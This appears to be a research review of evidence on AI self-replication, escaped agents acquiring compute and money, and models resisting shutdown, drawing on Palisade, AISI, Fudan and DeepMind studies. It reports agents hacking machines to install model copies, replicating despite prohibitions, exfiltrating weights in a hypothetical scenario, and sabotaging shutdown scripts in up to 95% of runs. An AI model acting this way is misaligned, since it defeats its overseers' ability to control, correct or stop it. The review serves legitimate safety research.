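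The 2025 study covered 32 models and made the task harder. The agent had to log in to obtain a separate computing environment on the same physical server, then copy itself there. The researchers left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so the agent had to notice what was missing. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, although one passage in the paper puts the number at nine. Agents built on Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B had the highest success rate, 70%. Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 30% of its trials. Models with higher scores on a general benchmark tended to succeed more often (correlation 0.69).

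Pan and colleagues also describe individual cases in which an agent copied itself despite obstacles such as restricted network access or too little disk space, and others in which it did so without an explicit instruction. These cases show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

One objection to both studies is that they gave the agents a lot of help. The weights were already on a disk the agent could read. In the 2025 study, the instruction included the login details, and the agent's own folder contained a script for starting the model. The researchers also improved the scaffolding, which prompted the model to plan three steps ahead and state what it had learned.

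The complaint about scaffolding seems weaker than the one about access, because an escaped agent could bring good scaffolding with it, but nobody would give it a login to a suitable machine. The studies therefore provide good evidence about installing and starting a copy, but almost no evidence about obtaining closed weights or a machine. Pan and colleagues left out closed models because the copies would not have been independent. They also observed that closed models ranked higher on relevant benchmarks than the models they tested, so it was reasonable to expect that closed models could manage the installation too.

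### Testing the stages separately

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more of the obstacles a real system would face. Its 2025 benchmark, RepliBench, includes simplified versions of buying compute from a cloud company and passing the identity checks that financial services require. It also covers obtaining model weights, installing copies and keeping access to the machines they run on.

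AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%. These rates are for separate tasks, so they don't mean either model could complete the whole process 60% of the time.

The leading models did best at simplified versions of obtaining money and compute, and worse at installing copies on the machines and keeping access to them. This is surprising because fairly weak models handled the installation in the Fudan tests, but that is probably because the tests differ in difficulty. The Fudan agents had a ready-made script, while RepliBench simplifies the identity checks and purchases that would probably be serious obstacles in reality. AISI withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't easily compare the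 two tests.

In another published RepliBench result, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, according to Air and colleagues. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure was whether at least one of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds on only 7% of individual attempts has about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. The rate for a single attempt matters more if a failed attempt would alert a cloud company or the police.

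AISI judged that the models it had tested were unlikely to replicate successfully in the real world, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. It had seen no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously. AISI says its tests may underestimate what models can do. In late 2024, for example, the best outside scaffolding improved success on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40%.

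### Replacing copies that someone removes

Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory have studied what agents do when they already have access to a computing cluster, a group of machines that work together. The cluster's management software can start another instance of a program on command, so the agent doesn't need to find weights or a machine.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put 21 models in charge of an online service and tested each one ten times in every setting. In one setting, the agent had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as demand changed. The instructions didn't mention replication, but the natural way for an agent to do this was to start more instances of its own service, and most did.

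The models differed much more in how many copies they made than in whether they could make them. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in every trial. Qwen made more copies than the task required in all ten trials, 66 in total, while Claude Sonnet 4 never exceeded the requirement and made 20. Some instructions prohibited the use of cluster resources, which conflicted with the task. Under those instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating altogether, but Claude Sonnet 4 still replicated in every trial.

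Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the models have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. That description seems too strong. Running too many instances of a service wastes money and could disrupt other work, but the extra instances stay on the operator's cluster, where the operator can delete them.

A later test from the same laboratory comes closer to testing whether an AI system can keep a copy running. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) told agents to keep their service available while an automated process repeatedly reduced the number of instances. Adding instances to the same group didn't work for long, because the process kept removing them. To succeed, an agent had to set up a separate group that the process didn't target.

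Of the 21 model variants, 18 started at least one extra instance, but only seven completed the move to a separate group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded most often, in 70% of trials. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. Qwen2.5-72B, which had copied itself in nine of ten trials at Fudan, started extra instances in 80% of trials here but never completed the move. In one failed run, it kept adding instances to the group that was shrinking. Other agents created extra separate groups after the first one was already working.

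An agent can therefore be good at making copies of itself but bad at keeping them running, even against a simple automatic process that never adapts. However, this experiment is weak evidence about systems in late 2026, because it used models from 2024 and 2025, and Liu and colleagues did not run it on the newer models they used elsewhere in their report.

### Breaking into a machine and copying a model there

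The 2026 study by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave agents less help than earlier tests had. After one initial prompt, each agent had to find a security flaw in a website, take control of the machine behind it and install a working copy of a model there, with no further human help. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

The open models copied their own weights. The closed models had no access to theirs, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B. Air and colleagues exclude runs in which the model refused the task, but the last column below counts them as failures.

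| Model | Successes | Rate without refusals | Rate with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
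| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring what a model can do, especially for open models, whose safeguards people can remove quickly and cheaply. The most striking result is how quickly the models improved. The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, and that of OpenAI's models rose from zero to a third of runs in seven months. The test did not include Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities.

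In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from a public website instead of transferring them from the original machine. The researchers had not suggested this. An agent that copies an open model may therefore not need to transfer the weights itself.

The targets were easy to break into because each had a single, simple flaw and no defences. The researchers also gave every target the processors needed to run the model. Most machines that host ordinary websites lack such processors, so an agent that broke into a typical web server would gain access but couldn't run a large model there.

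Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They saved the state of each machine after a successful run and used it as the starting point for an attack on a new target. Agents built on Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second target and 6% at the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B and its copies spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help after the first instruction, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment. The researchers had made each new target easy to find, and one completed chain isn't enough to estimate how often such attempts would succeed.

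People could also release self-copying agents deliberately, as they already do with ordinary malware. They could supply the first machine and choose an open model, which would remove the need to steal weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes deliberate release among the ways humans could lose control of AI.

While models were improving at these tasks, AI companies reduced the role of replication in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy originally treated autonomous replication as a reason for stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company made it a checkpoint that did not require stronger safeguards, and in 2026 it removed replication from the relevant list of thresholds. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so a worrying result no longer blocks a release.

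### How success rates combine over several steps

Suppose that replication takes six steps and an agent completes each one 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that it completes all six is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.53

An agent that looks reliable at every step would therefore fail to complete the whole process almost half the time. To complete it 90% of the time, the agent would have to succeed at each step about 98% of the time.

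Results from Air and colleagues show the same effect in practice. Agents built on Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of runs. In about 40% of those runs, the agent responsible for copying found the model files, and about three-quarters of the runs that got that far produced a working copy. Multiplying the three rates gives the overall success rate of 19%. Most of the failures came after the break-in, during work a competent engineer would consider routine.

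The 53% figure is too low if the agent can retry failed steps. With two independent attempts at each step, it would complete each one 99% of the time and all six 94% of the time. Repeating whole runs also helps, since an agent that succeeds in a third of its runs has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. A system with many poorly protected targets therefore doesn't need a high success rate on each.

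But retries help only when the agent can recover from a failure and has a fair chance of succeeding the next time. An agent without the documents for an identity check will fail it every time, and an agent may not get another try if a cloud company closes its account after a failed attempt. The Fudan agent that shut down its own model could not continue. Retrying also does little for an agent that doesn't recognise that a copy needs a running model.

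The steps may not be independent either. If the same 10% of runs go wrong at every step, perhaps because the agent misunderstood the task, the overall success rate is 90% rather than 53%. If each step fails in a different 10% of runs, the overall rate is 40%. Tests of separate stages, such as RepliBench, can't distinguish these cases. They may also miss errors that an agent makes early and carries into later stages.

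This calculation is a poor fit for keeping the copy running, which is a continuing task rather than a single step. A copy with a 90% chance of surviving each week has a 53% chance of surviving six weeks and less than a 1% chance of surviving a year. A group of copies could last much longer if it obtained new machines faster than people removed the old ones.

### How far models meet the replication condition

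The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence published in February, finds that current systems don't consistently show the abilities involved in loss of control, including replication. According to the report, when these abilities do appear in the laboratory, models usually fail in basic ways or humans detect them. It also concludes that current systems can't combine several of these abilities over long periods in the real world. The replication results it charts come from AISI's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the newer of which was almost a year old when the report came out.

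Three months later, Air and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6 completed a sequence of hacking, copying and installation in 81% of its runs, so the claim about basic failures no longer holds for easy targets. The claim about long periods in the real world still holds, because none of these experiments required a copy to survive for weeks while people looked for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, published in August, treats the newer experiments as early evidence about component abilities rather than proof that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

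The replication condition in the METR question is less demanding than that, because it requires only workable plans and allows the test to be a close simulation. Several open models have gone further and copied themselves, including onto machines they had to break into. These models meet the condition on any ordinary reading, although an evaluator could still object that the targets were too easy.

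The question is about the most advanced models, however, and most of those are closed. Opus 4.6 has shown that it can install another model on a machine it has broken into, but not that it could obtain its own weights, so it has not copied itself. A strict evaluator should therefore say that the leading closed models don't yet meet the replication condition, while a lenient one might accept the copying of Qwen as close enough.

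This distinction may soon matter less. AISI estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability. If that gap also applies to replication, an open model, whose weights anyone can download, should match Opus 4.6 on this test by about October 2026.

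## Could escaped systems gain resources faster than they were removed?

Copies of an escaped AI system would still run on machines that somebody owns. The owner can switch a machine off, and a cloud company can close an account when the payments stop. The copies would therefore spread only if they obtained new machines faster than they lost old ones. By late 2026, agents could obtain some resources, mostly in simplified tests. A population of agents that funds itself while people try to remove it is still hypothetical.

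### METR's threat model

A threat model describes, step by step, how a particular harm could come about. METR's first one for escaped systems, from 2023, concerns "autonomous replication and adaptation". Pan and colleagues compare it with similar models from OpenAI and DeepMind, and list resource acquisition, self-replication and self-improvement among the main abilities involved.

In November 2024 Clymer, Wijk and Barnes developed this into METR's "rogue replication" threat model, in which AI systems copy themselves across the internet and coordinate the copies. They saw no decisive barrier to large numbers of copies and doubted that anyone could shut down every copy after dispersal.

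A copy obtains money, buys compute, installs another copy on it and deals with whatever goes wrong, and then both copies repeat the process. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that selection could make the population harder to remove without anyone designing it that way, because copies that earn more or hide better would outlast the others. This only works if the copies differ. Identical copies would have the same weaknesses, and a defender who found one copy could look for the rest in the same way.

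An escaped system might also start with resources from inside an AI company. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, describes a hypothetical agent that expects its developer to modify it or shut it down. Over several weeks it obtains extra compute through requests that look legitimate and copies its weights to outside machines. It then earns rewards for reporting software flaws and uses the money to pay for more compute.

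METR has since put most of its stated effort elsewhere. Its *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August called tracking how much AI speeds up AI research "a top priority". Its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November listed three main areas of work: risk assessment, capabilities and monitoring. Replication is not a separate programme in that list, although METR's assessments of loss of control could include it. Neither report says that METR had come to see the threat as less serious.

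METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concerns "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. Such agents could escape supervision without leaving the company that runs them. An agent inside an AI company already has powerful computers around it, so it may not need to earn money to rent them.

### When the number of copies grows

Suppose that every copy saves its monthly profit and spends it on new copies. The number of copies then grows if:

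net income per copy / cost of a new copy > share of copies removed each month

Net income is what a copy has left after paying for its own compute. The cost of a new copy includes failed attempts to set one up. Removal covers any loss, including crashes, closed accounts and deliberate shutdowns.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each copy of an escaped system makes $500 a month after costs, and a new copy costs $2,000 to set up. Each copy then pays for a quarter of a new one every month, so the population grows by 25% a month if nobody removes any copies. If defenders remove 30% a month, it shrinks by 5% a month instead.

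| Share removed each month | Monthly change | 100 copies after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +25% | 1,455 |
| 20% | +5% | 180 |
| 25% | 0% | 100 |
| 30% | −5% | 54 |

A copy needs four months to save the $2,000 that a successor costs. If 30% of copies are removed each month, the average copy lasts about three and a third months, which is not quite long enough to pay for one.

The timing of the response matters as much as its strength. If defenders do nothing for a year, 100 copies become 1,455. If they then start removing 30% a month, the population takes more than four years to fall back to 100. Defenders who act late must therefore remove copies much faster than those who act early.

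Net income is also fragile, because it is the difference between two larger amounts, revenue and costs. Suppose a data-centre processor costs $2 an hour to rent. In its hacking tests, Palisade Research ran an open model with 122 billion parameters on two of them, which would cost about $2,920 a month. To make a monthly profit of $500, a copy would have to take in $3,420, and a 15% fall in revenue would wipe out that profit. A model with a trillion parameters, running on thirteen processors, would have to take in almost $19,500 to make the same profit.

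Those sums may overstate the cost per agent, because one set of processors can serve several agents at once. An agent could also avoid rent by using someone else's machine without permission. The owner would have good reason to remove it, so agents that avoided rent this way would probably be removed at a higher rate.

### What changes if copies work together

The condition above assumes that a thousand copies are a thousand times as productive as one. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) examines what happens if copies help each other. It draws on the Allee effect in ecology, in which animals do better in larger groups. In the strong form of the effect, a population below a certain size dies out, while a larger one grows.

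Their model counts a new system as a member only if it can help to add others, so a copied file or an idle machine adds nothing. Without cooperation, each member makes its own attempts to add members. If q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ the number of members a success adds and μ the share of the population lost in the time an attempt takes, the population grows when:

κ × q > μ

This condition doesn't include population size, so a large population has no better prospects than a small one. Growth depends entirely on how capable the individual agents are.

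With cooperation, the members share one attempt, and its chance of success rises with their number, N. Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through many possible sequences of actions, which the members divide among themselves. This leads to the formula:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a tested group of size N₀, and β measures how much the agents gain from working together. In the paper's example, β is 0.035, and a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time but needs 20% to make up for its losses. Doubling the group to 32 raises its success rate only to about 12%, but a group of more than about 463 would grow without any individual agent becoming more capable.

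That threshold is extremely sensitive to the inputs. By the same formula, doubling β would lower it to about 86, and halving β would raise it to about 13,400. If losses rose by half, so that the group needed a 30% success rate, the threshold would be about 21,000. A modest improvement in defence could therefore make a large difference, but nobody could say how large without measuring β.

Crawley and Tanaka also assume that each success adds members in proportion to the group's size, as if one discovery let every member set up new copies. That seems right for a flaw that many machines share, but wrong for a break-in at a single company. If each success instead added 50 machines regardless of the group's size, a population that lost 20% of its members each round could never stay above 250. Crawley and Tanaka also assume that compute doesn't run out and that a larger group is no easier to detect,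 though they acknowledge that both assumptions could fail.

There is some evidence that larger groups achieve more. Crawley and Tanaka cite a study in which success at reproducing software rose with the number of agents, up to 1,024. But none of the results they cite measures success at adding agents to a population, and they don't claim that any current population is near a threshold. Their practical concern is that developers test small groups and run large ones. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem, while its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16.

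The incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company suggests that escaped systems may not need to copy themselves to gain resources. Crawley and Tanaka treat it as recruitment, because agents that were already running joined the group through a shared message board. Such recruits bring their own compute, at least until their operator stops them.

### Could an agent pay its own way?

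To earn money lawfully, an escaped agent would have to find customers, do work they accepted and collect payment. There is better evidence about the work than about finding customers or collecting payment.

In 2025 the evidence pointed to a clear gap between what AI agents could do and what autonomous replication would require. Grey and Segerie put the threshold for autonomous replication at tasks that take weeks. They report METR's finding that GPT-5 completed half of software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By 2026 agents had closed much of this gap for some kinds of work. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR found that agents at AI companies completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. In one test, agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, and current agents can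 complete versions that would take a person weeks.

Customers can't always check the work easily, and they may not pay for work that only passes an automatic test. In mid-2025 METR gave an agent a small set of real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed a human review. Newer agents are much stronger, so that result is weak evidence about late 2026, but passing tests and passing human review are still different standards. METR also found in 2026 that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the work or to seem to have finished it, and a business run that way would have trouble keeping its customers.

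Collecting payment is easier than it used to be. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is almost the same as acquiring resources, because an agent can easily exchange it for goods and services. Some replication tests therefore check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet. But a wallet only lets an agent hold money, and the agent still needs someone to pay into it.

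Simulated businesses provide even less evidence of independent income. Setting prices well and making a profit in a simulated shop is useful evidence that an agent can plan, but the simulation's designers supplied the starting money, the account, and willing suppliers and customers. A real shop is a harder test, but if a company owns it, pays for the model and deals with the bank, the shop's revenue doesn't show that the agent could earn money on its own. A convincing test would charge the agent for its compute, give it no human sponsor and count only money from outsiders who could refuse to pay.

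Escaped systems might also make money from crime, which doesn't depend on satisfied customers. But crime gives victims, banks and police a reason to look for the system. It may therefore raise both the system's income and its risk of removal, so a system that made more money from crime wouldn't necessarily spread faster.

None of these results shows that a copy could make $500 a month after paying for its compute. They suggest that lawful software work is an increasingly plausible source of income, but they largely don't test whether a copy could run the business around that work.

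### Why growth might stall

Optimists can point to several obstacles that an escaped system would face even if it did good work.

Identity checks are the most immediate obstacle to escaped systems gaining resources. Grey and Segerie list passing these checks among the few areas where models in 2025 still fell short, along with keeping a copy running and getting past realistic security. They thought models could overcome these barriers within a few generations.

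A system could also find a person to help it. Grey and Segerie describe tests in which models claimed to have poor eyesight and so persuaded people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. Lending an account or a passport is a much bigger favour, but a system with a human accomplice would get past identity checks much more easily than one acting alone.

The second obstacle is hardware. A leading model might need much larger, specialised machines, as Air and colleagues note. These machines are expensive, so their owners have good reason to watch for unauthorised use. As copies took the easiest machines, the remaining ones would be harder to obtain. Small models that run on a personal computer avoid much of this problem, but they are less capable, so they would probably earn less and hide less well.

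Competition may be the most serious obstacle to escaped systems earning money legally. An escaped copy of an open model would offer the same work as companies that run the model legally. Those companies can sign contracts, buy compute in bulk and show customers who is responsible if something goes wrong. If price competition leaves them little profit, a copy with higher costs would lose money. Even an escaped copy of the best closed model would lose its advantage when a better model came out, unless it could improve itself.

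This argument assumes that the market for AI work is competitive and that the escaped copies have to take part in it. An agent with free compute could charge less than competitors that pay for theirs, and a customer who doesn't know that a supplier is an escaped AI system has no reason to avoid it. The argument is therefore strong against copies that earn money honestly and rent their machines, but weaker against copies that steal what they need.

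Defenders can use AI too. They could run more copies of equally good or better models, and they would have access to records that an intruder couldn't see. But an escaped system needs only some neglected machines, while defenders have to protect a great many. More capable models help both sides, and which side benefits more depends on whether defenders install the improvements.

### Removing copies that have dispersed

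METR's recent findings about removing rogue agents inside a company are reassuring for now. In 2026 it concluded that agents at AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or make one that could withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down. Agents performed much worse on tasks that required stealth, strategic judgement or a good understanding of an opponent, all of which matter for avoiding removal.

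METR had unusual access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but the companies could redact information, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. The conclusion may already be out of date, because the assessment covers mid-February to mid-March 2026 and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

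It also concerns an unusually favourable case, because a company that finds agents running on its own machines has the records and the authority to stop them. No single owner could stop copies that had spread across many countries. Investigators would first have to establish what they were dealing with, and the copies could multiply in the meantime. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who or what was responsible emerged as a key need.

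Vermeer (2025) examined the worst case in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, an American policy research organisation. He assumed that an AI system had spread or was about to spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He considered three options that might have global reach and that the United States could conceivably use alone at short notice.

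- **Nuclear explosions in space.** These would produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. The effect is very uncertain because buildings shield the equipment inside them. Exposing a tenth of the world's land to strong pulses might take about 150 detonations. The pulses would damage the power supplies that people depend on, and other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for an attack.
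- **Shutting down the internet.** This might stop copies from spreading and coordinating, but it would not remove them. The internet has no single off switch, and a capable system might find other routes. People would also have to hunt for the remaining copies without the internet.
- **Releasing specialised AI programs.** Some could use up the computing resources that the rogue system needs, and others could find and delete it. Such programs are still speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

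Vermeer concluded that existing technical tools were unlikely to be reliable or effective against a system that had already spread worldwide. He therefore stressed prevention and planning before a crisis.

His paper is good evidence against relying on a last-minute global remedy. We can learn much less from it about an earlier or weaker outbreak, because he deliberately left out local measures such as isolating networks and cutting power to data centres. He thought these were probably essential to an overall strategy, and he expected more targeted options to work better wherever people could identify the machines. A few thousand copies that need data-centre processors would be a very different problem from the system he assumed.

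Computer worms show why removing every copy is so hard. These malicious programs spread from machine to machine by themselves and can survive for years on computers that nobody updates. Most worms are tiny, run on almost any computer and cost their makers nothing to keep going. An agent built on a large model needs far more memory and processing power, so it is easier to notice and can run on fewer machines. But a capable agent could change its methods after each failure, while a worm usually repeats the same ones. The comparison supports the view that a few copies could last a long time, but it doesn't show that they could grow into a dangerous population.

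Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes companies' work on emergency measures and notes that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The removal rate in the growth condition will remain a guess until someone tests a kill switch against a capable system that is trying to avoid it.

### How far models meet the resource condition

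Whether models meet the resource condition in the METR question depends on how strictly the evaluators read "effectively".

On a lenient reading, models already meet much of this condition. They have completed simplified purchases of compute in the AI Security Institute's tests, and in Palisade's tests they took over machines powerful enough to run a large model. Those machines count as resources even if the agent earned no money. An evaluator who required only one successful acquisition under test conditions could reasonably answer "yes".

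On a stricter reading, an agent would have to pass real identity checks or get around them, cover its own costs and replace the machines it lost. The available results don't show any model doing all of this. They also come from separate tests of income, set-up and removal with different models, so nobody can use them in the growth condition to calculate whether a population would spread. The resource condition is therefore partly met, since agents can acquire a machine in a favourable test but haven't yet shown that they can support themselves. The replication condition is more fully met for open models.

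## Do AI systems try to avoid being switched off?

Some AI systems do in some tests. AI agents have disabled shutdown scripts, kept working after being told to stop and interfered with the shutdown of other agents. The rates of such behaviour range from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model and the wording of its instructions. Most of it looks like the agent persisting with a task, and there is little good evidence that current models value staying in operation for its own sake.

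That is less comforting than it sounds, because the main theoretical argument for shutdown resistance never relied on a survival instinct.

### The argument from instrumental convergence

In 2008, Steve Omohundro used ideas from microeconomics to argue that an efficient system with a goal would tend to improve itself, protect the goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid destruction or shutdown (as summarised in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin, 2026). Nobody has to program these tendencies in. For example, a chess program whose only goal is to win has a reason to stay on until the game ends.

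The philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated this as the instrumental convergence thesis. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so a highly capable system could have almost any goal.

Applied to shutdown, the argument has five steps:

1. An agent has a goal and chooses actions that make success more likely.
2. For most goals, the agent is more likely to succeed if it keeps running.
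3. The agent's model of the world includes this fact, and the fact that someone may switch it off.
4. The agent can do something to prevent that.
5. It will therefore tend to prevent shutdown, unless another of its goals outweighs the benefit.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the example of a machine that has to fetch coffee. It will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to prevent that. Russell says this reasoning applies to "more or less" any definite objective. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, highlights the words "more or less", since an AI system whose goal is to be shut down would be an exception.

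An AI agent can have a large incentive to avoid being switched off. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running and no chance if its operator switches it off. The operator is 50% likely to switch it off, but the agent could cut this to 10% by interfering with the switch. Interfering would raise its chance of finishing the task from 45% to 81%.

| Action | Chance of staying on | Chance of finishing the task |
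|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 50% | 45% |
| Interfere | 90% | 81% |

An agent that cared only about its task would interfere with the off switch, because doing so would raise its chance of success by 36 percentage points. But if training had also made it as averse to interfering as to a 40-point drop in its chance of success, it would leave the switch alone. Much of the theoretical dispute is about whether developers can reliably train in a strong enough aversion.

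In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines. Thornley considers an agent that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button isn't pressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the effects of doing so, which would set the counterweight in the example above to zero.

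### Where the argument could fail

The argument that an AI system would try to avoid being switched off assumes that the system has a lasting goal. Today's language models receive most of their tasks in prompts, and Conitzer notes that a prompt is only one influence on what a model does. A model whose aim ends with the conversation has little reason to protect itself afterwards. This objection is weaker for agents that work on the same task for days.

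An agent may also have several goals. Thorstad points out that staying on could serve one and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. Nobody can predict whether the agent will resist shutdown without knowing its goals and how it weighs them.

An urgent request to shut down is also a new sign that something may be about to go badly wrong. An agent that cares at all about the consequences should then become more willing to stop, even if it preferred to continue before the request. Thorstad thinks Thornley's theorem describes the agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop, and that this is the wrong moment for judging whether people could prevent a catastrophe.

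He adds that an existential catastrophe would defeat many goals. An agent whose actions would cause one would resist shutdown only if it placed no value on human welfare or had other goals that outweighed it. This argument is convincing for goals that depend on people, but an agent whose only goal was to prove theorems might not need anyone alive.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) gave another reason to expect resistance. They assumed that training determines how an agent values the situations it has met, but leaves its values in new situations open. For any set of values that favours shutdown in a new situation, they could construct another that favours staying on, by swapping the value of being off with the value of a state the agent can keep returning to. If there are many such states, far more sets of values favour staying on than favour shutdown, so an agent equally likely to learn any of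 these sets will probably resist.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely, because models apply what they learned in familiar cases to new ones. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either. He seems right, but models can apply these lessons imperfectly, and he accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests.

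Developers might also build agents that accept interruption. Thornley has proposed agents with no preference between shorter and longer runs. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained such agents in simple grid games, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had, and chose the game's length almost at random. Thorstad objects that an agent with no preference for more time will often give up the chance to do more useful work.

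Conitzer considers making shutdown the agent's main goal. Developers would arrange its surroundings so that any dangerous ability also let it reach an off switch. A weaker system couldn't reach the switch, so it would work on a secondary task. He acknowledges that the system might do damage on its way to the switch. People might also respond to a shutdown by turning the system back on and making the switch harder to reach, which would undermine the safeguard.

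*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats instrumental convergence as a conditional argument. Continued operation could become useful to a system, depending on its design and constraints, but that doesn't mean every capable AI must resist intervention. Only experiments can show how often real models resist it.

### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade Research, which later ran the hacking and replication tests, carried out the best-known shutdown experiments in 2025. An agent had to solve a series of maths problems and request each new one with a command. Partway through, it received a warning that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. It could make the request anyway or try to avoid the shutdown.

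OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it was not told to allow the shutdown, according to Chin. When it was told to, it sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports that, with the same instruction, OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the script in 12 of 100 runs and its o4-mini in one, while models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied every time.

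Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade extended the work to thirteen models in a 2026 paper. Thorstad reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to comply. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate only slightly further, to 67%. Telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered the rate to 2%.

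Chin gives a very different figure for Grok 4, reporting that it resisted shutdown about 90% of the time despite a strong instruction. Palisade varied the instruction's position as well as its wording, which may explain the difference. Either way, a small change in the prompt could make a model that nearly always resisted shutdown comply almost every time.

Thorstad thinks we can learn little about catastrophe from these results. The models were solving maths problems, so continuing to work did no harm, and all the results come from a single kind of task. He is also not surprised that a model given a task and no instruction about shutdown would try to finish the task. Once Palisade added a clear instruction about shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4.

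### Unclear instructions or self-preservation?

Researchers at Google DeepMind thought the models might have been unsure which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they ran a modified version of Palisade's test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the agent immediately made the request that would shut it down. Even looking at a file first counted as a failure, so their figures are not comparable with Palisade's.

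| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had finished the task | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. In the last three conditions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run, with 500 runs each. Even 1,000 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

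When Gemini failed to comply despite the warning in its instructions, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of these failures, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The researchers concluded that the models were confused about priorities. They did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but they thought the test's results depended too much on wording to measure one.

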